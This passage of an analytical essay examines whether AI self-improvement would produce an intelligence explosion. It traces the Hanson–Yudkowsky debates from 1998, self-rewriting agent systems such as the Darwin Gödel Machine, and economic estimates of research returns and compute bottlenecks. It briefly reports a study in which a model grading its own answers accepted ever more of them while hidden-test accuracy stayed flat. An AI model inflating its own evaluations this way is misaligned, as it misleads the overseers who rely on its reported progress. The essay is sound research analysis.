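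William Kitchen, another member of the list, found a different weakness the next day. The argument assumed that computers did not yet contribute to their own improvement, but they did. Engineers used software to lay out circuits, check them for errors and simulate them. The number of designers had also grown considerably. Moore's Law was therefore already the product of a feedback loop. Kitchen expected that intelligent machines would produce a similar curve, with a constant doubling time that might be shorter.

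Damien Sullivan made the same point on the list in September 1998. He doubted that anyone could have designed the chips of the day without their predecessors, at least within two years. Computers had taken over much of the work of remembering and evaluating designs, while people still came up with the ideas. He thought the next step was obvious, but saw no reason why it would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential."

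Kitchen and Sullivan were right that feedback does not have to be explosive. But all their evidence comes from feedback loops that include people, which may be a poor guide to loops that don't. Suppose software does nine tenths of a design job instantly and people do the rest. The job then takes a tenth as long as before, and faster chips cannot shorten it further, because people still do their part at human speed. That limit disappears only when machines do the last tenth as well.

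Hanson tested the argument against history on 18 September 1998, using a longer version from Yudkowsky's website. He called it the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. As he read it, the doubling time of computer hardware shortens in proportion to the amount of thinking that goes into it. It was unclear whose thinking counted. If everyone's did, hardware should have improved faster as the population grew. Yet for a long time it did not improve at all, and the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time. If only hardware researchers' thinking counted, the doubling time should have fallen in proportion to the growth in their numbers over the previous fifty years. Hanson believed it had not, though he had no figures and asked the list for some. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers the following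 year would halve the doubling time.

Hanson's comparison probably understates what faster researchers could do, because it involves adding researchers rather than speeding them up. Two engineers may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other, while one engineer who thinks twice as fast has neither problem. But the comparison is still evidence against the simple rule that twice the thinking gives twice the speed of progress, and the four-year sum depends on that rule.

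Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He wrote that recursive Moore's Law was not plausible because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue for ever, or that AIs would have the same abilities and doubling time as human researchers. He called the passage a "least-case argument" because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in intelligence as opposed to speed. The passage was meant to show that the record of human progress no longer applies once technology can improve the minds that create it.

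This was a retreat from 1996, when he had presented the sum as a refutation of Hanson. It is also hard to see how a scenario can be the least that would happen if, as he now said, it does not plausibly describe what would happen. His actual forecast in the same message came from his confidence as a designer. He thought that with a computer as powerful as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could create a mind with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the singularity would come between an hour and a year later.

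### Whether self-improvement is different in kind

Earlier that month Hanson had asked what Yudkowsky based his estimates on, if not on other cases in which intelligence had grown. Yudkowsky answered that no other case was similar enough. He was describing a "seed AI", his name for an AI built to understand and rewrite its own design. It could start well below human level if it was good at this one task. Nature contains nothing like it, because evolution optimized the human brain, which he wrote as "A" optimized by "B". If people took control of their own genetics, "A" would be optimized by "B", which was optimized by "A". A seed AI would be "C" optimized by "C".

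Two days later, on 10 September, Yudkowsky expressed the difference as an equation. If y is the system's ability and y' is the rate at which it rises, then for a seed AI

y' = P(y)

where P stands for progress. The rate depends on the ability itself. For the human brain it depended on evolution, which did not speed up when people became smarter.

The equation does not specify how the rate depends on the ability, so it allows exponential growth, hyperbolic growth or a slowdown, as Sandberg's growth equation does. It also fits an economy whose technology helps people to invent more technology, so it cannot show that a seed AI would behave differently from an economy. Yudkowsky called the equation an analogy that showed the flaws of other analogies, and said he would bet "all my worldly possessions" that the AI would not follow it.

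He predicted a series of "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". The AI would improve rapidly while each gain sustained the next, then get stuck until people improved the design or added computing power. He thought the first major obstacle would be getting the AI to form symbols, and the next would be getting it to design its own architecture. After that, it would reach human intelligence. A sudden burst of optimization would then take it far beyond the human level, though he labelled this last step a guess.

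In these posts, Hanson drew three lessons from human history. First, people make the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder, which offsets the advantage of being smarter. Second, growth is social, because the whole world economy improves together. Third, large, easy improvements are very rare, so most growth comes from accumulating small ones. He accepted that an AI could change some parts of its own design more easily than people can change theirs, but argued that economies had also been accumulating ways to change themselves. He questioned why an isolated seed AI would find a long stream of large, easy improvements when nothing else had.

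For human genetic evolution, Yudkowsky agreed with the lessons only over the past 50,000 years. Over longer periods he saw long stability interrupted by leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. Hanson replied that such breakthroughs had raised growth rates but had not produced sudden jumps in level. For example, the number of Cro-Magnons did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. Evolution had made people smarter, and they had then produced more culture and more people, but their greater intelligence had not led to further increases in intelligence.

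That is a good reason to doubt Hanson's comparison, but it weakens Yudkowsky's use of the Cro-Magnons just as much. If their sudden rise did not involve the relevant kind of feedback, it is not a precedent for what such feedback would do.

### A few big insights or many small ones

A seed AI working alone could leap ahead if progress in AI came from a few deep insights, but would need a long time if progress came from accumulating a vast number of small ones. Both men cited the career of computer scientist Douglas Lenat as evidence.

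Lenat's program EURISKO worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb. It could apply them to heuristics themselves and so improve its own rules, which made it an early, limited case of recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that he would have given a 5 per cent chance of a singularity when Lenat ran it. Lenat later worked on Cyc, a very large store of common-sense knowledge. According to Hanson, Lenat concluded from EURISKO that researchers had already found most of the big insights, and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge.

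Hanson added that if half a dozen insights accounted for most progress in AI, someone could write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky wrote down five, with a sentence or two for each. They included the insight behind EURISKO and the idea behind neural networks, which is to catch a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He thought a short statement could still take years to understand, and gave general relativity in two sentences as an example. He also thought Lenat was simply wrong, because Lenat's success had come from one big insight, while Cyc, which relied on many small ones, had failed to achieve any of its major goals.

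Today's AI came from neural networks, not from EURISKO or Cyc. This supports Yudkowsky's view that one general idea can matter more than any amount of hand-entered knowledge. But neural networks were already an old idea in 1998, and they needed decades of faster hardware, more data and many small technical improvements before they produced anything close to general ability. Modern networks also absorb an enormous number of facts from text, which Lenat thought a capable machine would need. The history therefore gives little support to the idea that a big insight brings a sudden leap.

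### The search for a working model

Ten years later, nobody on the SL4 list could point to a program that did what a seed AI was supposed to do. On 15 June, Mahoney (2008) asked in *Is there a model for RSI?* whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement, even a very simple one. He wanted a simulated world in which agents with less than human intelligence made themselves more intelligent. He excluded genetic algorithms, which make random changes and use an outside test, not chosen by the agent, to select which to keep. The agents also had to work out how to improve without outside information.

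Mahoney gave arguments for and against recursive self-improvement. In its favour, he estimated that a human brain can learn about a billion bits of knowledge, while its genetic instructions contain only about ten million, so people should be able to understand their own code. Against it, he argued that a computer program cannot output a program with greater algorithmic complexity (roughly, the length of its shortest description) than its own. He also argued that an agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.

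Mahoney's own figures for the brain weaken his complexity argument. A brain ends up with a hundred times more information than its genes contain because it learns from the world, and a self-improving program could do the same. His argument about testing is harder to answer, and most of the thread that followed was about it.

Stuart Armstrong offered what he called a "crude" and "simplistic" model in which artificially handicapped agents improved themselves by removing the handicap. Mahoney objected on 20 June that this counted only if the agents could tell for themselves whether their offspring were free of the handicap, and that in any case they could never exceed the level they would have had without it. Armstrong admitted that he had not found a proper solution. He thought he had shown that very simple agents could improve themselves without evolution, and that there were approximate ways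 to measure intelligence above the human level. He thought only an actual example could fill the gap between the two.

Mahoney then tried to construct a model using problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. In his first attempt, an agent makes a randomly altered copy of itself, the two play chess, and the loser dies. After many rounds the survivor should play very well, but once the agents play perfectly there is nothing left to improve. Factoring larger and larger numbers has no such ceiling, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it is hard because many have tried and failed, so an agent that succeeds has shown only that it is slightly more capable than they were. In his last attempt, the agents make up their own problems. He thought this version might be simple enough to test in software, but he expected it to fail because altered copies would on average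 be less intelligent than their parents, and the contests would not detect intelligence well enough to make up for that.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Programs that rewrite themselves now exist. Their theoretical precursor is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It changes its own code only when it can prove the change is beneficial, but such proofs are impractical to find for real systems. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaced proof with testing. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent edits its own code. The edited version then attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive, where later rounds can build on it.

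*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised the score on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent in 80 rounds. But much of the system stayed fixed. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that the language model was frozen. The agents also could not change the designers' procedure for reviewing past results and choosing what each agent should improve. In Yudkowsky's notation, the language model, which does most of the thinking, affects the rate of progress P but is not part of y.

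Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, improves programs that people give it by combining code written by a language model with automatic evaluation and evolutionary search. An improved program feeds back into the search only if the search or its language model depends on that program, as with software for training the model.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, written by the system's developers, argues that better results on coding tasks mean the system has also become better at improving itself, because rewriting its own code is a coding task. This is Chalmers's proportionality thesis applied to programming ability. A later paper, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the claim and found a mismatch between an agent's score and its ability to produce better agents. Its method therefore chooses which agents to develop by estimating how well their descendants would do.

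Zhang and colleagues also tried the method outside coding. Their "hyperagents" combine two parts in one program, a task agent that does the work and a meta-agent that edits the whole program, including itself. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The table gives the median results of five runs on two other kinds of task, measured on test problems that were not used to select the agents.

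| Task | Starting agent | Hyperagents | Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | Human-designed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.590 | 0.630 |
| Designing the reward for training a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348 | 0.348 |

Without manual adaptation, the Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero on both tasks, because its designers had written its fixed instructions for coding tasks. The hyperagents needed no manual adaptation and scored higher than the adapted version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

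The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 is less dramatic than it looks, because the starting agent scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format, and a coin toss would get about half of these yes-or-no predictions right. Some of the gain therefore resembles Armstrong's model, in which agents recover an ability that a handicap had hidden. The robot results are harder to explain this way. In training, the agents designed rewards that taught the robot to walk forward. In the final test, they had to design one that made it raise its body as high as possible. The hyperagents almost always found rewards that taught it to jump, while the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often produced rewards that only taught it to stand tall.

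Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving agents. They gave hyperagents that had developed on the paper and robot tasks a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Each meta-agent had 50 rounds to produce a better grader and could not edit itself during the test. The original meta-agent had a median improvement of zero, and agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved little, but the evolved hyperagents produced substantially better graders. Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved meta-agent, which had acquired general tools such as a persistent memory and a way to track performance. This is much closer to what Good described than a higher coding score is, because the system improved something it then used to make further improvements.

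Other systems from 2026 make different parts editable. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), an agent compares several agents' attempts at the same task before it edits its code, whereas earlier systems based each edit on a single attempt. Dream-RSI replays its past discoveries to improve its strategy for exploring possible solutions, and leaves the coding agent unchanged. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) describes POISE, which automatically proposes and tests algorithms for training models, a part that the Darwin Gödel Machine did not change. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found that nearly all systems that modify the software around a model change one component and freeze the rest.

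These systems partly meet Mahoney's conditions. A language model can read a program and its past failures and propose a specific change, so the changes are no longer random. But most of these systems still use a test that people chose to select which changes to keep. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is an exception, since its evaluators evolve together with its agents. This raises Mahoney's concern that the evaluators may not be able to recognize real improvement. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a study in which a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on a hidden test did not change.

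Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies, of which 90 described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Only 60 per cent of the 90 tested the final system on tasks that were not used to select it, and only 22 per cent checked the results of two or more complete reruns. Most of the studies measured whether the final product was better. Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test to find out whether the *improver* is better. An earlier and a later version of the improver start from the same system with the same budget, and the researchers compare what they produce. Four of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver had made this comparison.

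An intelligence explosion would require each new improver to beat its predecessor in repeated swap tests, and for the gains to compound in Chen and colleagues' sense, the margin would have to grow from test to test. Zhang and colleagues write that their results, obtained with a frozen model and a fixed set of tasks, do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

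## Diminishing returns: the condition that decides between the two

Whether that margin grows or shrinks depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Hanson's 1998 comment on Vinge's essay also includes his point that people make the easiest improvements first. He wrote that some people picture an engineer working to make itself 1 per cent smarter, and assume that the task stays equally hard as the engineer improves. Under that assumption, the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time.

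Hanson gave examples in which improvement gets harder instead. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so extra schooling eventually adds less. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades, yet Moore's Law had continued at the same pace because design had become harder too. In these cases growing ability and growing difficulty roughly cancelled out, but Hanson did not measure the strength of either, which economists have an equation for doing.

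### The growth equation

Let A be the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI software (how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power). Let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. The economist Charles Jones proposed a law in 1995 that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply to software among other things. It sets the percentage growth rate of A equal to

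c·R^λ·A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make it only about 50 per cent faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) is Hanson's objection in numerical form. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth that the same researchers can achieve by 29 per cent.

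While people do all the research, growth slows for any β above zero unless research effort keeps rising. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research, the number of times A doubles when cumulative research input doubles. When A and R both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Most of the estimates below use some version of this calculation.

Now suppose that AI does the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate becomes

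c·A^(λ−β)

This is equivalent to Sandberg's growth equation with φ equal to 1+λ−β. Growth speeds up if r is above 1, is exponential if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1. The table gives an example of each case, along with recursive Moore's Law. Time is measured in units of the first doubling time.

| Case | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings | Time for the whole series |
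|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 7.5 | 11.2 | 15 |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 | 0.8 | 107% | 13.9 | 41.8 | no limit |
| λ = 1, β = 0 (recursive Moore's Law) | infinite | 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Yudkowsky's four-year sum therefore assumed that researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find. The other three cases look alike at first. After ten doublings, when A has grown about a thousandfold, the doubling time has only halved if r is 1.2 and only doubled if r is 0.8.

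The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25, r is still 1.2, but the whole series of doublings takes 29 times as long as the first doubling, instead of 15 times.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same closed loop but notes that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

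His other qualification is that A may never become infinite. In the equation, every gain feeds back immediately, but real AI systems improve in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test each successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period, so A cannot become infinite. For example, if each round has a fixed length and adds A² to A, the number of digits in A roughly doubles every round but A stays finite, whereas the continuous version of this rule reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth can be much faster than exponential without A ever becoming infinite, and Ord thinks this is the normal result once r is high enough for acceleration.

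### The count of chip researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb supplied the figures on hardware researchers that Hanson had asked the Extropians list for. They found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages.

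Hanson had guessed right. Research effort had grown enormously without shortening the doubling time, so ideas for better chips had become much harder to find. Bloom and his colleagues found the same pattern in other industries. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) summarize the result by saying that stable growth requires ever more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

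But the same figures imply a high r. Over roughly four decades, chip density doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled just over four times, which puts r at about 5. If computers did the research, their output rose in line with chip density, and λ were 1, each doubling would take 57 per cent as long as the last, and Yudkowsky's sum would come to 4.7 years instead of 4. The increasing difficulty of chip design by itself therefore barely weakens his argument.

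Other factors weaken it more. If λ is 0.6, the sum rises to about seven years. Ord points out that Moore's Law has also required increasing amounts of capital, and that there is a limit to how quickly manufacturers can bring a new generation of chips into production. Intelligent chips could think faster without removing either limit.

### Estimates for software

Improving software doesn't require new factories, so a closed loop could arise there first. Estimates of r are also closest to 1 for software.

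Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program that its developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. Successive versions needed less computing power to play equally well. Allowing for random fluctuations and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when the developers introduced neural networks, they estimated r at about 0.83. At that value, the progress of a chess program that did its own research would slow down. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, uses a default of 1.25, which it attributes to the same survey's results across several kinds of software.

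The estimate of r depends heavily on what counts as research. For chess, one could count only the people working on the leading programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. The smaller group can grow much faster because it starts with so few people, and faster growth in R means a lower r. An estimate can also be too high if it leaves out an input that grew quickly, such as the computing power used for experiments. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort explains past progress significantly better than the assumption that effort made no difference. Such estimates are therefore a weak basis for a forecast that depends on whether r is 0.9 or 1.1.

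In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research while the stock of computers stayed fixed. They compared the rate of software improvement with growth in the number of researchers. For language models, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running an equally good model halved every 3.6 months from late 2021, but some of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on a halving time of six months for both. Because software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, they concluded that the loop could probably overcome diminishing returns.

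Image recognition improved more slowly, with efficiency doubling every 15 or 16 months. Eth and Davidson also cite a study of algorithms in general, which found that nearly half of the families examined had hardly improved on large problems over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. Language models are the most relevant case, but the field attracted researchers because progress was fast. If AI research moved to a different approach, r could change.

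Two other studies from 2025 used similar methods. Davidson and Thomas Houlden based their estimate on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made separate estimates for vision and language models. Ho and Whitfill found some evidence of returns above 1, but they thought the data were weak and the models used for estimation were badly specified, and they called for experiments.

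The most detailed estimate so far is in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He combined four measures of how fast AI has become more efficient, giving priority to the fall in computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI laboratories about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of 1.07. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that software efficiency and research inputs both tripled every year, which gives an r of exactly 1.

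| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI software and research inputs | 1 | – |
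| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of these ranges include 1, so the data are compatible with both acceleration and a slowdown. The estimates in the seven rows are also not fully independent, because they use many of the same figures on efficiency and headcount.

An r only slightly above 1 would also make the two models hard to tell apart for a long time. If r is Tadepalli's 1.07, λ is assumed to be 1, and efficiency starts by doubling every nine months, as it does in his figures, the series would take about 17 years to reach its limit. The first thousandfold gain would take a little over six years, compared with seven and a half under plain exponential growth. The doublings could start much faster, because Eth and Davidson expect that full automation would soon supply many times more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. But that would be a single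 jump in R, and whether progress continued to accelerate afterwards would still depend on r.

### Efficiency, capability and partial automation

Tadepalli objects to the standard equation's assumption that enough weak researchers are as good as one excellent researcher. The equation implies, he argues, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

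He therefore separates *efficiency*, the amount of research that AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can perform, from *capability*, the share of research tasks it can perform. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same computers have to spread their work over more tasks.

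Tadepalli's central estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, so he thinks efficiency is the more likely obstacle. He drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges in the published evidence, and 49 per cent of them produced an explosion, though he stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest progress in efficiency produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of progress in efficiency would settle more of the question than better measurements of everything else in his model combined.

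Cunningham and colleagues drop the closed loop's assumption that research effort doubles whenever software efficiency doubles, which is only true once AI does all the research. Until then, a gain in efficiency has to make AI more capable, and the more capable AI has to raise research effort. They multiply r by the strength of both links, and progress sustains its own acceleration only if the product is above 1. With r at 1, crossing that threshold would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, to raise research effort by 15 per cent. Their rough estimate for recent systems is 9 per cent. They think the figure is rising, so it could pass 15 per cent.

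### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. In a loop that improves only software, the number of AI researchers grows but the computing power available for experiments does not.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for scarce experiments, for example by choosing them more carefully or running them on smaller models. If σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually limits progress no matter how many researchers there are.

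Suppose researchers and computing power contribute equally at the start, and the number of researchers then rises a thousandfold while computing power stays the same. If σ is 2, effective research effort rises 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, it slightly less than doubles, and adding even more researchers could not raise it beyond double its starting level.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the conditions for explosive growth. If σ is above 1, r must still exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, the required r rises with computing power's share of research, so a share of one half requires r to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, software growth can be explosive only if ideas get *easier* to find as technology advances. They think this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

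They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If firms respond by using a lot more computing power per employee, computing power and labor are good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well above the threshold.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. As AI models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. The relevant quantity would then be the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the scale of its largest models. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

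The data are too poor to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of the computing power used for training, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for the same company and year, in which 90 per cent of research and development computing went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. The estimate of σ would not be affected if the assumed ratio were wrong by a constant factor, but it would be if the true ratio changed over time. Such a change would most affect the second version, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed.

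Eth and Davidson argue that the bottleneck could be eased because more efficient algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so AI researchers could keep getting more experiments out of the same computers. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this is not possible, because the same improvements also raise the effective size of the leading models, and therefore the size of a useful experiment.

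Discoveries made on small models may not carry over to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which Hans Gundlach and others found that better algorithms raised training efficiency 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. If many improvements work only at large scale, a loop with fixed computing power would run out of ways to use its discoveries. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their computing power kept growing, and might have found different ones if it had not. Researchers cannot tell from the record which explanation is right, because computing power grew throughout.

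### How many researchers can work at once

If λ is constant, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. This implies, implausibly, that a large enough team could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of trying to raise a factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence.

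Trammell's solution is to add a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Better tools raise this limit. An accurate simulator, for example, would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once. If the limit rises as quickly as the number of AI researchers, the usual condition on r still applies. If it rises more slowly, but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens and takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely.

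In Trammell's model, an r below 1 therefore still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one, so the estimates in the table are more useful for arguing against an explosion than for one. Trammell notes that AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their work instantly. Faster software could also make each of them think more quickly, which avoids some of the problem, although experiments would still take time. Hardly anyone has measured how quickly the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find when additional agents mostly repeat one another's work.

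Other feedback loops could relieve these shortages if AI designed better chips, built more of them, or earned the money to buy them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a subjective probability of about 50 per cent that the software loop could sustain acceleration alone, 65 per cent for improvements in chip technology, and 80 per cent for chip production.

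*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the research loops with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. A loop that runs through chip factories and the wider economy is closer to smooth acceleration than to a machine rewriting itself, even if its growth is explosive.

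### Yudkowsky's case for strong returns and Thorstad's case against

By 2013 Yudkowsky had accepted that the argument depended on returns. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he called the central question one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to improve minds.

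Yudkowsky's most important evidence was human evolution. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and natural selection produced the difference without any increase in selection pressure. Larger brains use more energy and make birth more dangerous, yet selection kept favouring them for millions of years. Yudkowsky inferred that the benefits of each increase in intelligence must have continued to outweigh these drawbacks, so the returns cannot have been falling steeply. He thought the history of science was a poorer guide because science grew by adding more people with the same kind of brain, who could exchange ideas only slowly, whereas an AI could improve the brain itself.

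This is evidence that β was low for brains over the range between apes and humans, which Hanson's examples from schools and factories do not address. It is weaker evidence about r in a closed loop, because brains evolved by natural selection, and that process did not become better at improving brains as they grew. Reproductive success also does not measure intelligence directly. If people mainly competed with one another, selection could have kept favoring the more intelligent even as each gain in ability became smaller.

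The philosopher David Thorstad made the opposite case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He took the hypothesis to be that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude beyond the average person. He argued that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, which its supporters had not supplied. Ideas get harder to find, as the count of chip researchers shows. Any part of the process that does not speed up can become a bottleneck, and physical limits eventually stop every kind of growth. Exponential increases in computing power have also brought only roughly linear improvements in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

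The growth in the number of chip researchers supports Thorstad's argument less than it seems to. It shows that β is above zero, which everyone in this debate accepts, but r for chips was still about 5.

His point about linear improvement depends partly on the choice of units. On the scale used to rate chess players, each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds. Tadepalli points out more generally that the level of technology has no natural unit. Estimates of r for software avoid the problem by measuring how much computing power a fixed performance requires. Linear improvement is also compatible with acceleration. If every doubling of efficiency adds 50 rating points and the doublings come faster and faster, the rating also rises faster and faster.

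Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is correct, bottlenecks would stop a software loop whatever the value of r. Thorstad is also right to ask for evidence that acceleration would last, and Cunningham and colleagues show how it might not. Suppose an AI system's total computation is the sum of what two algorithms use, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress speeds up at first, then stalls once the other algorithm uses nearly all the computation. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

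Chalmers answers that returns need to hold up only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence. His side therefore has less to prove, but it still needs more evidence than the record provides. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. That is between nine and ten doublings in training speed, and the research behind them drew on a growing workforce and supply of chips. With r at 1.2, ten doublings of a closed loop would only halve the doubling time.

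## How much AI speeds up AI research: the measurements

Most estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all the research. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, based on a July 2025 expert workshop, reports that some people see AI's growing role as a sign that fully automated research is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The pace of progress is a better test of these views than AI's share of the work, which both sides can expect to rise.

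Smooth acceleration predicts that AI tools will help researchers as better chips and programming languages did before, and that progress will continue at roughly its old rate. If AI is recursively improving itself, doubling times should keep shrinking without a corresponding increase in spending or staff. A single drop in doubling time is not enough to show this, because a tool that makes every researcher 50 per cent faster and then stops improving would also steepen the trend once.

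The condition about spending matters because spending has grown enough to explain a good deal of acceleration by itself. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing power is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

A weak loop would also be hard to detect. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, the doubling time is only 19 per cent shorter after three doublings, and few measurements of AI progress are precise enough to detect a change that small.

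### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known series is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, gives AI agents software tasks and rates each task by how long it would take a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes about half the time. In the first version, from March 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

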